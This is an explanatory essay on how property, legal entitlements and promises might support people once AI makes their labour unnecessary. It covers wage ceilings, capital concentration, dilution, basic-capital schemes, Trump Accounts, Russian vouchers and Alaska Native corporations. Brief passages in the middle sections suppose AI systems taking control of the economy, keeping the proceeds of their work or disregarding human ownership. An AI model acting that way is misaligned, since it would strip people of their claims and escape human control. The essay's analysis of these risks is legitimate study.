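# Asset ownership and entitlements as support for people whose labour is no longer needed

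## What labour leverage does and what would have to replace it

Most people live on wages, their own or those of somebody who supports them. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask what people would live on if machines did all productive work. Proposals include shares in companies, state investment funds that pay citizens a dividend, a tax-funded basic income, a right for everyone to some computing capacity, and promises by AI companies to give away part of their profits. All of these are *claims*, or recognised rights to part of what an economy produces. The people who would depend on them are *non-producers*, people whose work nobody would pay for because a machine does it better and more cheaply.

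Rich countries already support millions of people who do not work, such as children and pensioners. But a large working population supports them, and most of them have been part of it or will be. Employers also need something in return for the wages they pay, unlike those who pay benefits. *Labour leverage* is the bargaining power people have because others need their work, their taxes or their service as soldiers. Assets or entitlements that replaced people's wages may or may not also replace this bargaining power.

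### How being needed protects people

The simplest form of labour leverage is the ability to stop working. An employer who refuses a demand loses output for as long as the workers stay out. On 30 December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, began a sit-down strike inside General Motors' plants that lasted 44 days. The company could not build cars in volume without them, and in February 1937 it recognised their union. Strikes are usually unnecessary, because a worker who could leave for another job has a smaller version of the same power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a study of how people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI workers instead.

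Taxes work more slowly. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that employees in the EU received about 52% of value added in 2023, and that governments taxed this income at 37% and income from capital at just under 20%. For every 100 euros of value added, governments therefore collected roughly 19 euros from labour and 9 from capital. A government that relies this much on taxing labour has a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and in work, whatever it thinks of them. It also needs them to pay without much coercion. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax, a flat charge on almost every adult, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Millions did not pay, crowds rioted in London, and in 1991 ministers announced that they would scrap it.

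Military service has also given people leverage. In the First World War, Britain conscripted men who had no vote, and politicians found it hard to keep refusing them one. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or older who had served. Soldiers and police also have leverage in peacetime, because they can refuse an order to act against the population they come from.

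Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, trace much of what people like about modern states to the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave states reason to build schools and extend political rights. They suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. This is hard to test because no state has ever been able to do without people.

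Leverage also requires that people can withhold what others need from them, which depends on law and organisation as well as on demand for their work. Plantation owners in the American South needed the work of the people they enslaved, and took it by force.

### Why wages would stop being the main income

*Full automation* means that machines can do every task in production without human work. This is a stronger condition than the automation of most jobs. The *capital share* is the share of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. In the EU figures above it is about 48%, partly because Bastani and colleagues count the earnings of the self-employed as capital income. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour in the United States has received around 60% of GDP for over a century.

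The usual explanation for this record in a century of labour-saving machines is that each machine took over only some tasks, and the rest still needed people. Growth made those people scarcer relative to everything else, so their pay rose with output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. As long as human thinking is essential to production, it is the bottleneck, and AI's share of income eventually falls back. Once human thinking is no longer essential, AI takes a growing share of the economy.

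Labour's share of output can fall well before wages do. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if AI and workers are close substitutes, meaning that employers readily swap one for the other when prices change. With the model's baseline numbers, a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so labour's share falls even though workers earn slightly more.

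Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, follows this through to the end. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with computers, and computing capacity that grows without limit. Suppose a computer can do an accountant's work with a certain amount of computation. No employer will then pay the accountant more than that computation costs, so every wage has a ceiling. In his basic model the ceiling stays put in the long run while the machines multiply. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

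H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing capacity it would take to reproduce everyone's work and Q is the capacity of the machines. When the two are equal, workers get at most half of all income. When the machines have 99 times as much, workers get at most 1%. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, which puts all of humanity at very roughly 10^26 to 10^28, and an estimate of 10^54 for what the economy might eventually run. The last figure is speculative, but the result does not need it. It needs only that Q goes on growing and H does not.

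Some economists, including Restrepo, expect people to keep some paid work even then, for instance in hospitality or live performance. How well any work would pay is disputed. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing capacity and human skill were the only scarce resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks other scarce resources will determine wages. Land and energy are limited, machines can use them too, and enough machines could drive up the price of land until a day's wage no longer buys a day's food. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

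A common reply to Barnett is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. He answers that the principle guarantees some gain but not its size, so people could always find work in the machine economy and still not earn enough to live on. Restrepo accepts that his own result fails if other resources are scarce, but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy as well. If he is right, claims would top up a wage that people could live on, whereas if Barnett is right, people would need claims to survive. In both cases, nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

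The state's position changes too, because its money would come from the owners of machines. At the EU tax rates given above, moving all income from labour to capital would cut the combined tax revenue from about 29% of value added to about 20%, though this stretches the figures far past the modest shifts that Bastani and colleagues study. A government could live with that, particularly in a much larger economy, or it could raise the tax on capital.

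### Displacement in late 2026

Labour still has leverage in late 2026, and the signs of displacement are early and disputed. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US is a nonprofit founded by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, to help workers into new careers, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The report's main finding is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the total of about 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend.

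Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. They attribute the gap between employment and its earlier trend to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the broader economy. They caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and firms that hired heavily during the pandemic have been cutting back since. The size of the gap also depends on which years are used to draw the trend line.

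Meanwhile the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment grew by several million. Guastella (2026) reports in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* that, according to another Burning Glass analysis, this may be the best job market in years for people without a college degree. Hill (2026) concludes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that new research strengthens the case for AI's role in the job market for graduates, and that the correction in tech hiring is still a factor.

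*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people in them actually use AI. In the occupations with high use, it finds a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners lost most, and top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on missing office jobs. It may mean that AI weakens people's bargaining position before it takes their jobs, or that nobody can yet separate the effects of AI from everything else that happened after 2023.

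Forecasts do not settle whether people's labour will still be needed. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that about 11 million workers would have to change occupation. That would continue the historical pattern, in which new tasks appear and people do them. Under full automation, machines would do the new tasks as well.

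Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to protect workers' bargaining power while they still have it. Irwin and Brown report that he would put full employment ahead of cash payments and spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services, because a tight job market lets workers hold out for better pay. This works where the public needs the carers and teachers. If machines could do the same work better for less, such a job would be an entitlement that required people to work, and the government could end it without losing anything.

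### Property, entitlement and promise

Barnett points out that people whose wages fall below subsistence need not starve, since they could live on dividends, government welfare or charity. These examples match the three kinds of claim.

*Property* is a claim that somebody owns, such as a share in a company, a plot of land or a data centre. The owner can usually sell it, and it continues without a yearly vote. A *legal entitlement* is a claim that a law gives to everyone who meets its conditions, such as a state pension or a basic income, and the legislature that passed the law can amend it. A *promise* is a commitment to pay that a company or a rich individual makes, either in a contract or only in a public statement.

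These categories overlap. A citizen's dividend from a state investment fund comes from property, but the state owns the property and the citizen has an entitlement. Ownership itself consists of entries in registers that courts and police uphold, so an owner relies on the state almost as much as a pensioner does. The important question about any claim is whether it is *enforceable*, meaning that its holder can make an unwilling party pay.

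### Four tests for any claim

People must first acquire a claim, either to property or to an entitlement. Somebody whose wages have stopped cannot save up to buy shares, so most people would have to get property while they still earn, or receive it as a gift or by law. Entitlements usually go to citizens or residents of the state that grants them, which does little for people in countries that own few of the machines. People can use their labour leverage to win claims of both kinds, but only while they still have it.

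The claim must also keep pace with growth. A payment fixed by law in real terms that starts at a fifth of average income is worth only a fortieth once average income has doubled three times. Its holder can still buy the same things, unless land and food prices have risen faster than the price index, but has fallen far behind everyone whose income grew. Governments may have a motive to let this happen. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, automation makes the EU economy 12% larger, but the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services expand to meet demand. It falls by 1.5 points if the government holds services fixed in real terms. Cash benefits that follow prices or wages likewise shrink as a share of the economy, which also improves the budget.

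A claim can rise in value without providing any income. A company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and shareholders who sell shares to live on have fewer the next year. A right to computing capacity provides no income until someone rents the capacity or buys what it produces.

Last, those who could cancel the claim must keep honouring it. A legislature could repeal a benefit, controlling owners could arrange for small shareholders to get nothing, and AI systems that ran the economy might be able to disregard human ownership altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that distributed wealth can prove fleeting if governments later withhold it, and proposes giving people some economic leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labour. One reason employers keep paying wages is that they would soon have no workers if they stopped. Restrepo observes that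 if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, and that after AGI nobody would miss us. A party that owes a dividend or a benefit would save money and lose nothing by stopping the payment, unless it gains in some other way by paying.

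## What share of a fast-growing economy existing owners would keep

Some people already own shares, land or machines that would gain value or income from full automation. How well these assets would support them depends on what share of the economy they would still own after it had doubled many times. Some economists expect the richest people alive at the transition, and their heirs, to end up with nearly everything, while some AI researchers expect the share held by all human owners to shrink to a small fraction.

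### Why the capital share would rise

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless wars, reckless heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns than the poor. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay of December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that his account is wrong about the past but probably right about the future.

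Trammell and Patel start from the standard view that capital and labour have been *complements*, meaning that a lot of one achieves little without the other. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as rich people accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less and wages rose. This limited how much owners gained from accumulating capital, and the capital share in developed countries mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this view for the American economy.

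Advanced AI and robotics would make capital a substitute for labour, so even the millionth robot would be useful without anybody to operate it. Owners could keep accumulating robots without lowering their returns, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an objection from the debate that followed, which is that machines wear out, so their number would level off and the capital share would stay below 1. This would be right if each new machine added less output than the one before. It would be wrong if machines could build new machines faster than the old ones wore out, as Trammell and Patel expect once labour is no longer a bottleneck.

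### Who owns capital now

If nearly all income goes to owners, income comes to be distributed much as ownership is. Trammell and Patel measure both distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Doubling it gives the average gap between two randomly chosen people as a share of the average amount. For American incomes before redistribution the coefficient is 0.42, so the average gap is 84% of the average income. For wealth the coefficient is 0.75.

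The Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares is well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of these shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel calculate 0.9 by assuming that households within each group own equal amounts. Ownership is unequal within the groups too, so the true figure must be higher. About 25% of Americans have no net wealth, and in 2022 about 42% owned no stock.

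If everybody's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. Trammell and Patel suggest it would reach about 0.95, because the most productive assets are also the most concentrated. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stay at that level only if everyone also paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Richer people have tended to save more. They also earn higher returns, because good advice and access to young companies have fixed costs that only a large fortune can cover. Under full automation, falling returns and rising wages would no longer offset these differences, and the gap would widen without limit. Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as almost the only way to prevent this.

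Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Once production no longer needs workers, countries would keep roughly the relative incomes set by their starting capital. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn around 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Families would also be unable to catch up, because one that spent its capital could never earn it back by working.

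### Houses and AI shares

About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house close to the worst asset to hold when machines take over production. Nobody needs it to make chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. The land under it is rarely worth much by itself. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers mostly pay for a building that slowly decays or, in cities, for being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less.

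A house still saves its owner rent, and that saving is worth more if Barnett is right that machines will drive up the price of land. But the house provides no money for food, and an owner who sells it needs somewhere else to live.

Company shares are a better stake for those who can buy the right ones. Trammell and Patel pointed out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American could not do so through a retirement account. Private firms' share of American corporate capital had risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expected this share to keep rising, partly because outsiders struggle to value secret technology, and partly because companies gain little from selling shares to the public once the public owns almost nothing.

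The xAI example is out of date, and the largest AI companies evidently still want to raise money from the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that SpaceX now owns xAI. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

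The public, though, could buy shares only after the valuation had risen sharply, and few shares were on offer. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $965 billion in May, according to the broker IG (2026). By the listing, the valuation had roughly quadrupled in nine months, though some of the increase was new money from investors. Anthropic then sold only about 5% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that it set aside up to 20% of those shares, or up to about 1% of the company, for small investors.

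Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic and that Amazon probably held about as much or slightly more. Small investors whose pension funds held Google or Amazon shares therefore already had a small indirect stake in Anthropic, but the 42% of Americans who own no stock did not.

### Software, chips and robots

Shares in AI software may also be a poor long-term stake. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka treat production as a combination of physical capital, K, and instructions, S. Physical capital includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines, and either people or AI software can supply the instructions. One form their model can take is

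Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below 0,

where Y is output and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of physical capital. The negative θ makes the two inputs complements, so that more instructions add little without more machines to carry them out. If pay follows contribution to output, the income of instructions divided by the income of machines is

((1 − α)/α) × (S/K)^θ.

With α at one half and θ at −1, the ratio of instructions' income to machines' income is K/S. When S and K are equal, half of all income goes to machines and half to instructions. When there are 99 times as many instructions as machines, 99% goes to machines.

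The three economists expect something like this once AI can do all the thinking. A company can copy software onto every available chip almost at once, but each chip and robot has to be built. Physical capital then becomes the bottleneck and its share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software both approach zero. The software share may rise sharply before it shrinks.

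This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware, because if both grew at the same rate, each would keep a steady share. A software monopoly could also keep more than it contributes for a while. If the result holds, shareholders in an AI company would eventually depend on the data centres and robots it owned. Scott Alexander takes a similar view of the chip company Nvidia in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks AI could replace Nvidia's work because it is purely intellectual, so an investor would at some point want to move into physical capital. He thinks index funds are safer than trying to time that move.

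In the cases so far, people own all the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka also consider a case in which AI systems keep the proceeds of their own work, either because companies allow it or because the systems take control. As long as these systems respect human property, two economies grow side by side. In one, people own the machines and use AI at most as a tool. AI systems own the machines in the other, which grows much faster.

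The human economy's share of the total tends to zero, even if the human economy itself never shrinks. Inequality among people may rise at first and then fall, because people no longer own the fast-growing part of the economy. In the model, it makes no difference to a country's people whether AI systems or foreigners own the capital, because they don't receive the income in either case. The arrangement might not last, because both economies need land, energy and minerals, and the planet has a limited supply of each.

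### How new wealth could dilute old wealth

*Dilution* is the fall in an owner's share of total wealth when new wealth goes mostly to others, even if the owner's own wealth grows. The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects it to happen to human owners in general, without any theft or war. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) he gives five reasons:

1. Capital changes its form. It once consisted mostly of farmland, and then factories and railways made the new fortunes. People who own most of today's capital may own little of whatever comes next.
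2. Nobody can buy a slice of everything. Index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. Some of these need so little outside money that investors never get a large stake.
3. Owners cannot charge each user exactly what their capital is worth to that user. A landlord who has only known farming cannot tell how much a factory on his land will earn, so the factory owner keeps much of the gain. AI systems that could own property would build up capital in the same way.
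4. Small losses compound. If 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, and faster growth brings the rounds closer together.
5. Shareholders have little control over managers, who know the company better and have more reason to concentrate on it. AI managers would be smarter and faster still.

Compounding only enlarges a loss that one of the other causes has started. Owners with weak control over managers may lose influence long before they lose money. The remaining causes all involve newcomers who have something existing owners lack, such as a new kind of asset or knowledge of a new industry.

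At present those newcomers are people. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires. The company had given them shares because it needed their skills. Under full automation, no company would need anyone's skills. Trammell and Patel therefore expect less dilution than in the past, because new companies would no longer take wealth from old fortunes once the entrepreneurs are machines that people own and bequeath. Beren is considering AI systems that keep what they earn, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will own property. Even if AI systems own nothing, owners of houses and old firms could still lose share to owners of chips and new firms.

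### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren compares human owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics but became minor figures within 100 to 200 years. Britain is a good place to test this comparison because it industrialised first and its aristocrats kept their estates through the change.

Piketty estimates that farmland fell from nearly two-thirds of national capital in Britain and France in the early 18th century to less than 2% now. But the decline started late. In the 1870s, about a century after the first cotton mills, some 7,000 people still owned around four-fifths of the land in Britain and Ireland. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880. Farm rents were also well above their level of a century earlier, so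 landlords had not become poorer as industry made other people rich.

The fall came when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. British wheat prices more than halved between the early 1870s and 1894. France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs, but Britain, where most men could vote by then, did not. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new inheritance tax with a top rate of 8%, which it had raised to 40% by 1919.

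Some landowners escaped. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry his coal to Manchester and grew very rich from it. The Grosvenor family owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and its head, the Duke of Westminster, is still among the richest people in Britain.

This history supports the point that capital changes its form, since the owners who prospered held coal or building land. It is weaker evidence that dilution happens quickly, but Britain's output doubled only two or three times in the century before the 1870s, and a much faster economy could fit those doublings into a few years. Politics also helped shrink the great estates. British workers could withhold labour that owners needed, which helped them win the vote, and governments that needed their votes taxed the estates. Non-producers would not have that leverage over the owners of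 machines.

### Ten doublings

Dilution can be harmless or ruinous, depending on its rate. Suppose existing owners start with the whole economy and lose a fixed fraction d of their share each time the economy doubles in size. After n doublings, their share is (1 − d)^n and their wealth is (2(1 − d))^n times its starting value. Ten doublings make the economy 1,024 times as large.

| Fall in owners' share at each doubling | Share left after ten doublings | Wealth compared with the start |
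|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
| 25% | 6% | 58 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | unchanged |

Existing owners receive none of the new wealth if their share of the total halves each time the economy doubles. If their share falls by a quarter at each doubling, they receive half of the new wealth that their earlier share would entitle them to. Beren guesses that established owners now capture less than half of new value. If so, their share falls by more than 25% at each doubling, and after ten doublings it is below 6% of its starting level. Ten doublings take about 234 years at 3% annual growth and about 26 years at 30%.

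An owner can suffer the worst of these outcomes even without newcomers. If they spend all their returns, their holding stays the same size, so their share of the economy halves each time the economy doubles. Most non-producers with small holdings would have to spend all their returns because they would have no other income, while a billionaire could reinvest nearly everything. Even if everyone earned the same rate of return, the small holder's share would fall to about a thousandth of its original size after ten doublings.

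### Relative and absolute wealth

Not everybody thinks a falling share is a problem. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He writes that everybody else would be fine even if a few oligarchs owned the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander's serious point is that a tiny share of an enormous economy is still a lot. But people would depend on one rich man keeping his promise, and would have no property of their own to fall back on if he didn't.

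Zvi also thinks absolute consumption matters most. He would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, and freedom from ageing, while other people owned galaxies. By his account, Patel disagrees and finds it hard to justify leaving galaxies to the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Zvi does take seriously the objection that great wealth soon becomes political power, which its owners could use against everyone else's claims. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion is basic mathematics if people remain the main owners and the law protects property on any scale, but he expects neither premise to hold.

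Relative wealth also determines who gets things that machines cannot make more of, such as land on Earth. If land keeps a constant share of total spending while the economy grows 1,024-fold, its price also rises 1,024-fold. An owner who is 357 times richer can then afford only 35% as much land as before, and one whose wealth has not changed can afford 0.1%. This would affect people slowly at first, because natural resources account for only about 5% of income today. Trammell and Patel think that share could stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet.

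Both measures give the same result for people who own nothing, because growth multiplies what a person starts with. About a quarter of Americans start with nothing or with debts. Zvi expects that people without capital would have to live on charity from the state or private donors, or die.

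## Giving every person a share in productive assets

*Universal basic capital* is a scheme that gives every person a share in income-producing assets. People who own nothing would get their first stake without having to save for it out of wages.

### Where the shares come from and what they pay

A government can buy shares with tax money, hand over firms it already owns, or order companies to issue new shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a proposal by Garman, a retired Berkeley professor, under which large firms would transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund. The fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Firms might move abroad to avoid contributing, so Garman suggests basing each firm's contribution on its sales inside the country.

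Suppose all companies together give up a fraction s of their shares, and the population receives these in equal parts. Somebody who owned k, when the average person owned m, now owns

(1 − s)k + sm.

The gap between any two people shrinks by the fraction s, and so does the Gini coefficient. If s is 20%, a coefficient of 0.9 for share ownership falls to 0.72.

The same 20% stake would pay little today. If capital receives 40% of all income, each person would get 8% of average income, or less if companies reinvest some of their profits. Under full automation, capital's share of income approaches 100%, so each person would get close to 20% of an average income that might be far higher.

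Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that basic capital is the only policy in their survey that changes who owns the assets. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income could leave everyone with the same money to spend, but the existing owners would keep the machines. They would have reason to hide assets, move them abroad and lobby for a benefit that grows more slowly than profits. The economists call this last point speculative.

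They also find that basic capital keeps pace with growth without indexing, because a right to a fixed fraction of all capital grows as the total grows. A one-off gift of shares in today's companies is a weaker claim, because it follows only those companies and new firms would dilute it like any other old holding.

People could instead receive cash and buy shares themselves. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) give three reasons a government might still prefer to hand out capital. People who are used to living on wages may save too little, widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and small investors may pay more than a large scheme would for the same assets. A shareholder can also keep receiving dividends from a company that leaves the country, whereas a government may lose the power to tax it.

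### Roemer's coupons

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the economist John Roemer worked out an early full design for citizen ownership of firms. *Equal Shares* (Roemer 1996) proposed two kinds of money, dollars for buying ordinary goods and coupons for buying shares in firms. The state would give every citizen the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood, and nobody could legally exchange them for dollars or give them away. Shareholders would receive dividends in dollars for life. When they died, their shares would return to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

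Roemer's coupon scheme leaves a stock market in place, since people can sell one share for coupons and buy another, and it stops the rich from buying out the poor. But it also gives older shareholders a bad incentive, because they cannot cash in a share or leave it to their children. They would gain if the firm sold its machines and paid out the proceeds as dividends while they were alive. Roemer later changed the design so that citizens had to invest through mutual funds, each with a balanced mix of ages among its holders.

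Roemer tested the ban on sales in a small model, in which rich, middling and poor citizens all start with equal shares in every firm. When they can sell shares for goods, the poor and middling sell many of theirs to the rich, even though everyone is equally well informed. The rich then depend more on profits and favour looser limits on pollution. At one assumed level of political influence for the rich, pollution is 50% higher than under the ban. The poor and middling are better off under the ban at every level he reports, though firms invest less. These results are calculations for an invented economy. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues that the real scheme would create perverse incentives for firms, shareholders, officials and entrepreneurs.

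Roemer expected only part of people's income to come from coupons. He put profits at 15% to 30% of national income, so dividing them all equally would still have left most people dependent on wages. Under full automation, the same rules would divide nearly all national income.

### Current proposals and American children's accounts

Basic capital has gained political support in the United States since AI companies became so valuable. Gizmodo reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has directed officials to study it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, though a public fund would hold them, according to Fortune (2026). Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* proposes building on the investment accounts for children that Congress created in July 2025.

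Trump Accounts, which are US investment accounts for children, opened on 4 July 2026. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parent asks for it. Other children can have accounts but do not get the $1,000. The money goes into low-cost funds that track American shares. Families and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Donations from charities do not count towards that limit. With few exceptions, nobody can withdraw money before the child turns 18. Ordinary retirement-account rules then apply, including a 10% penalty on most withdrawals before age 59½, though withdrawals for college tuition or a first home are exempt from the penalty.

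In a September survey, 55% of eligible parents knew of the accounts and 5% had opened one. Because few parents had applied, the Treasury automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children on 1 October, bringing the total to nearly 70 million, but a parent still has to claim each account. By early December about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

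The White House says 27 million Trump Accounts hold over $9 billion, an average of about $330 each, or $130 across all 70 million accounts. *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports that charitable gifts made up $2.6 billion of the first $4.5 billion, twice the government's contribution. The largest pledge, $6.25 billion from the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan, is mostly for children in poorer areas. More than 90% of it was still unclaimed in late November, according to *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026). Nearly a million accounts were then claimed over the Thanksgiving weekend, largely because SpaceX and Elon Musk had announced gifts of SpaceX stock.

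Trump Accounts would provide very little to live on. Fox Business' *More than 4 million children enrolled in Trump Accounts savings program* gives an estimate that the $1,000 deposit alone would grow to between $3,000 and $13,800 in 18 years. Someone who then withdrew 4% a year would get $120 to $550 annually, before any penalty.

The accounts could also widen the gap between rich and poor children. At 6% growth, the $1,000 becomes about $2,850 by age 18. With the maximum family contributions, the account reaches about $191,000, according to a projection in InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*. Children who have received the $1,000 own it, but the deposits will stop for those born after 2028 unless Congress renews them.

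### Russian vouchers

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka say that basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings, but they do not model this. Russia came close to testing the claim when it privatised state industry in the 1990s.

From October 1992 the Russian government offered every citizen, children included, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. About 144 million of 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

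Most people received far less. Vouchers sold on the street for roughly $5 to $25, and at $20 each the whole population's vouchers were worth about $3 billion. Prices in Russia rose about ninefold during 1993, so families short of food or medicine had good reason to sell their vouchers for cash. Hundreds of funds collected vouchers from tens of millions of people, and many of the funds later collapsed or disappeared without paying anything worthwhile. A voucher's value also depended on where its holder used it. According to widely repeated figures, one voucher bought about 6,000 shares in the gas company Gazprom in the Perm region and about 30 in Moscow.

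Employees could also get shares in their own firms on favourable terms. Surveys by Joseph Blasi and Andrei Shleifer found that by 1994 workers and managers together held about 65% of the average privatised Russian firm. Managers and outside investors then bought many of the workers' shares, sometimes from people whose wages were months late. According to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business owners controlled about 40% of sales in a large sample of Russian industry by 2003.

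Sales by poor voucher holders explain only part of this. The most valuable oil and metals companies passed to a few bankers mainly through a separate scheme in 1995. The government pledged its stakes in them as security for loans, which it did not repay. A controlling stake in the oil company Sibneft went for about $100 million. Courts also did little for small shareholders when managers moved profits out of their companies. People had little reason to keep shares that paid no dividends, and a ban on selling them would not have produced any.

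### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. These were 12 regional corporations, a thirteenth for people living outside the state, and some 200 village corporations. Each of roughly 80,000 people typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village one.

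Earlier laws had given Native Americans individual plots of land, much of which outsiders soon acquired. This time Congress banned the sale of shares for 20 years. As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. In 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted it. Holders can leave shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, so some people now own more than others, but outsiders have not bought control.

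The payments have varied widely. Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the area around Anchorage, made large profits in telecommunications and in 2000 paid a special dividend of about $50,000 to each holder of 100 shares. Arctic Slope, which has oil on its land, has paid several thousand dollars in good years. Other corporations have paid a few hundred dollars a year, and some paid nothing for long periods. The law reduces these differences by requiring each regional corporation to share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue with the others.

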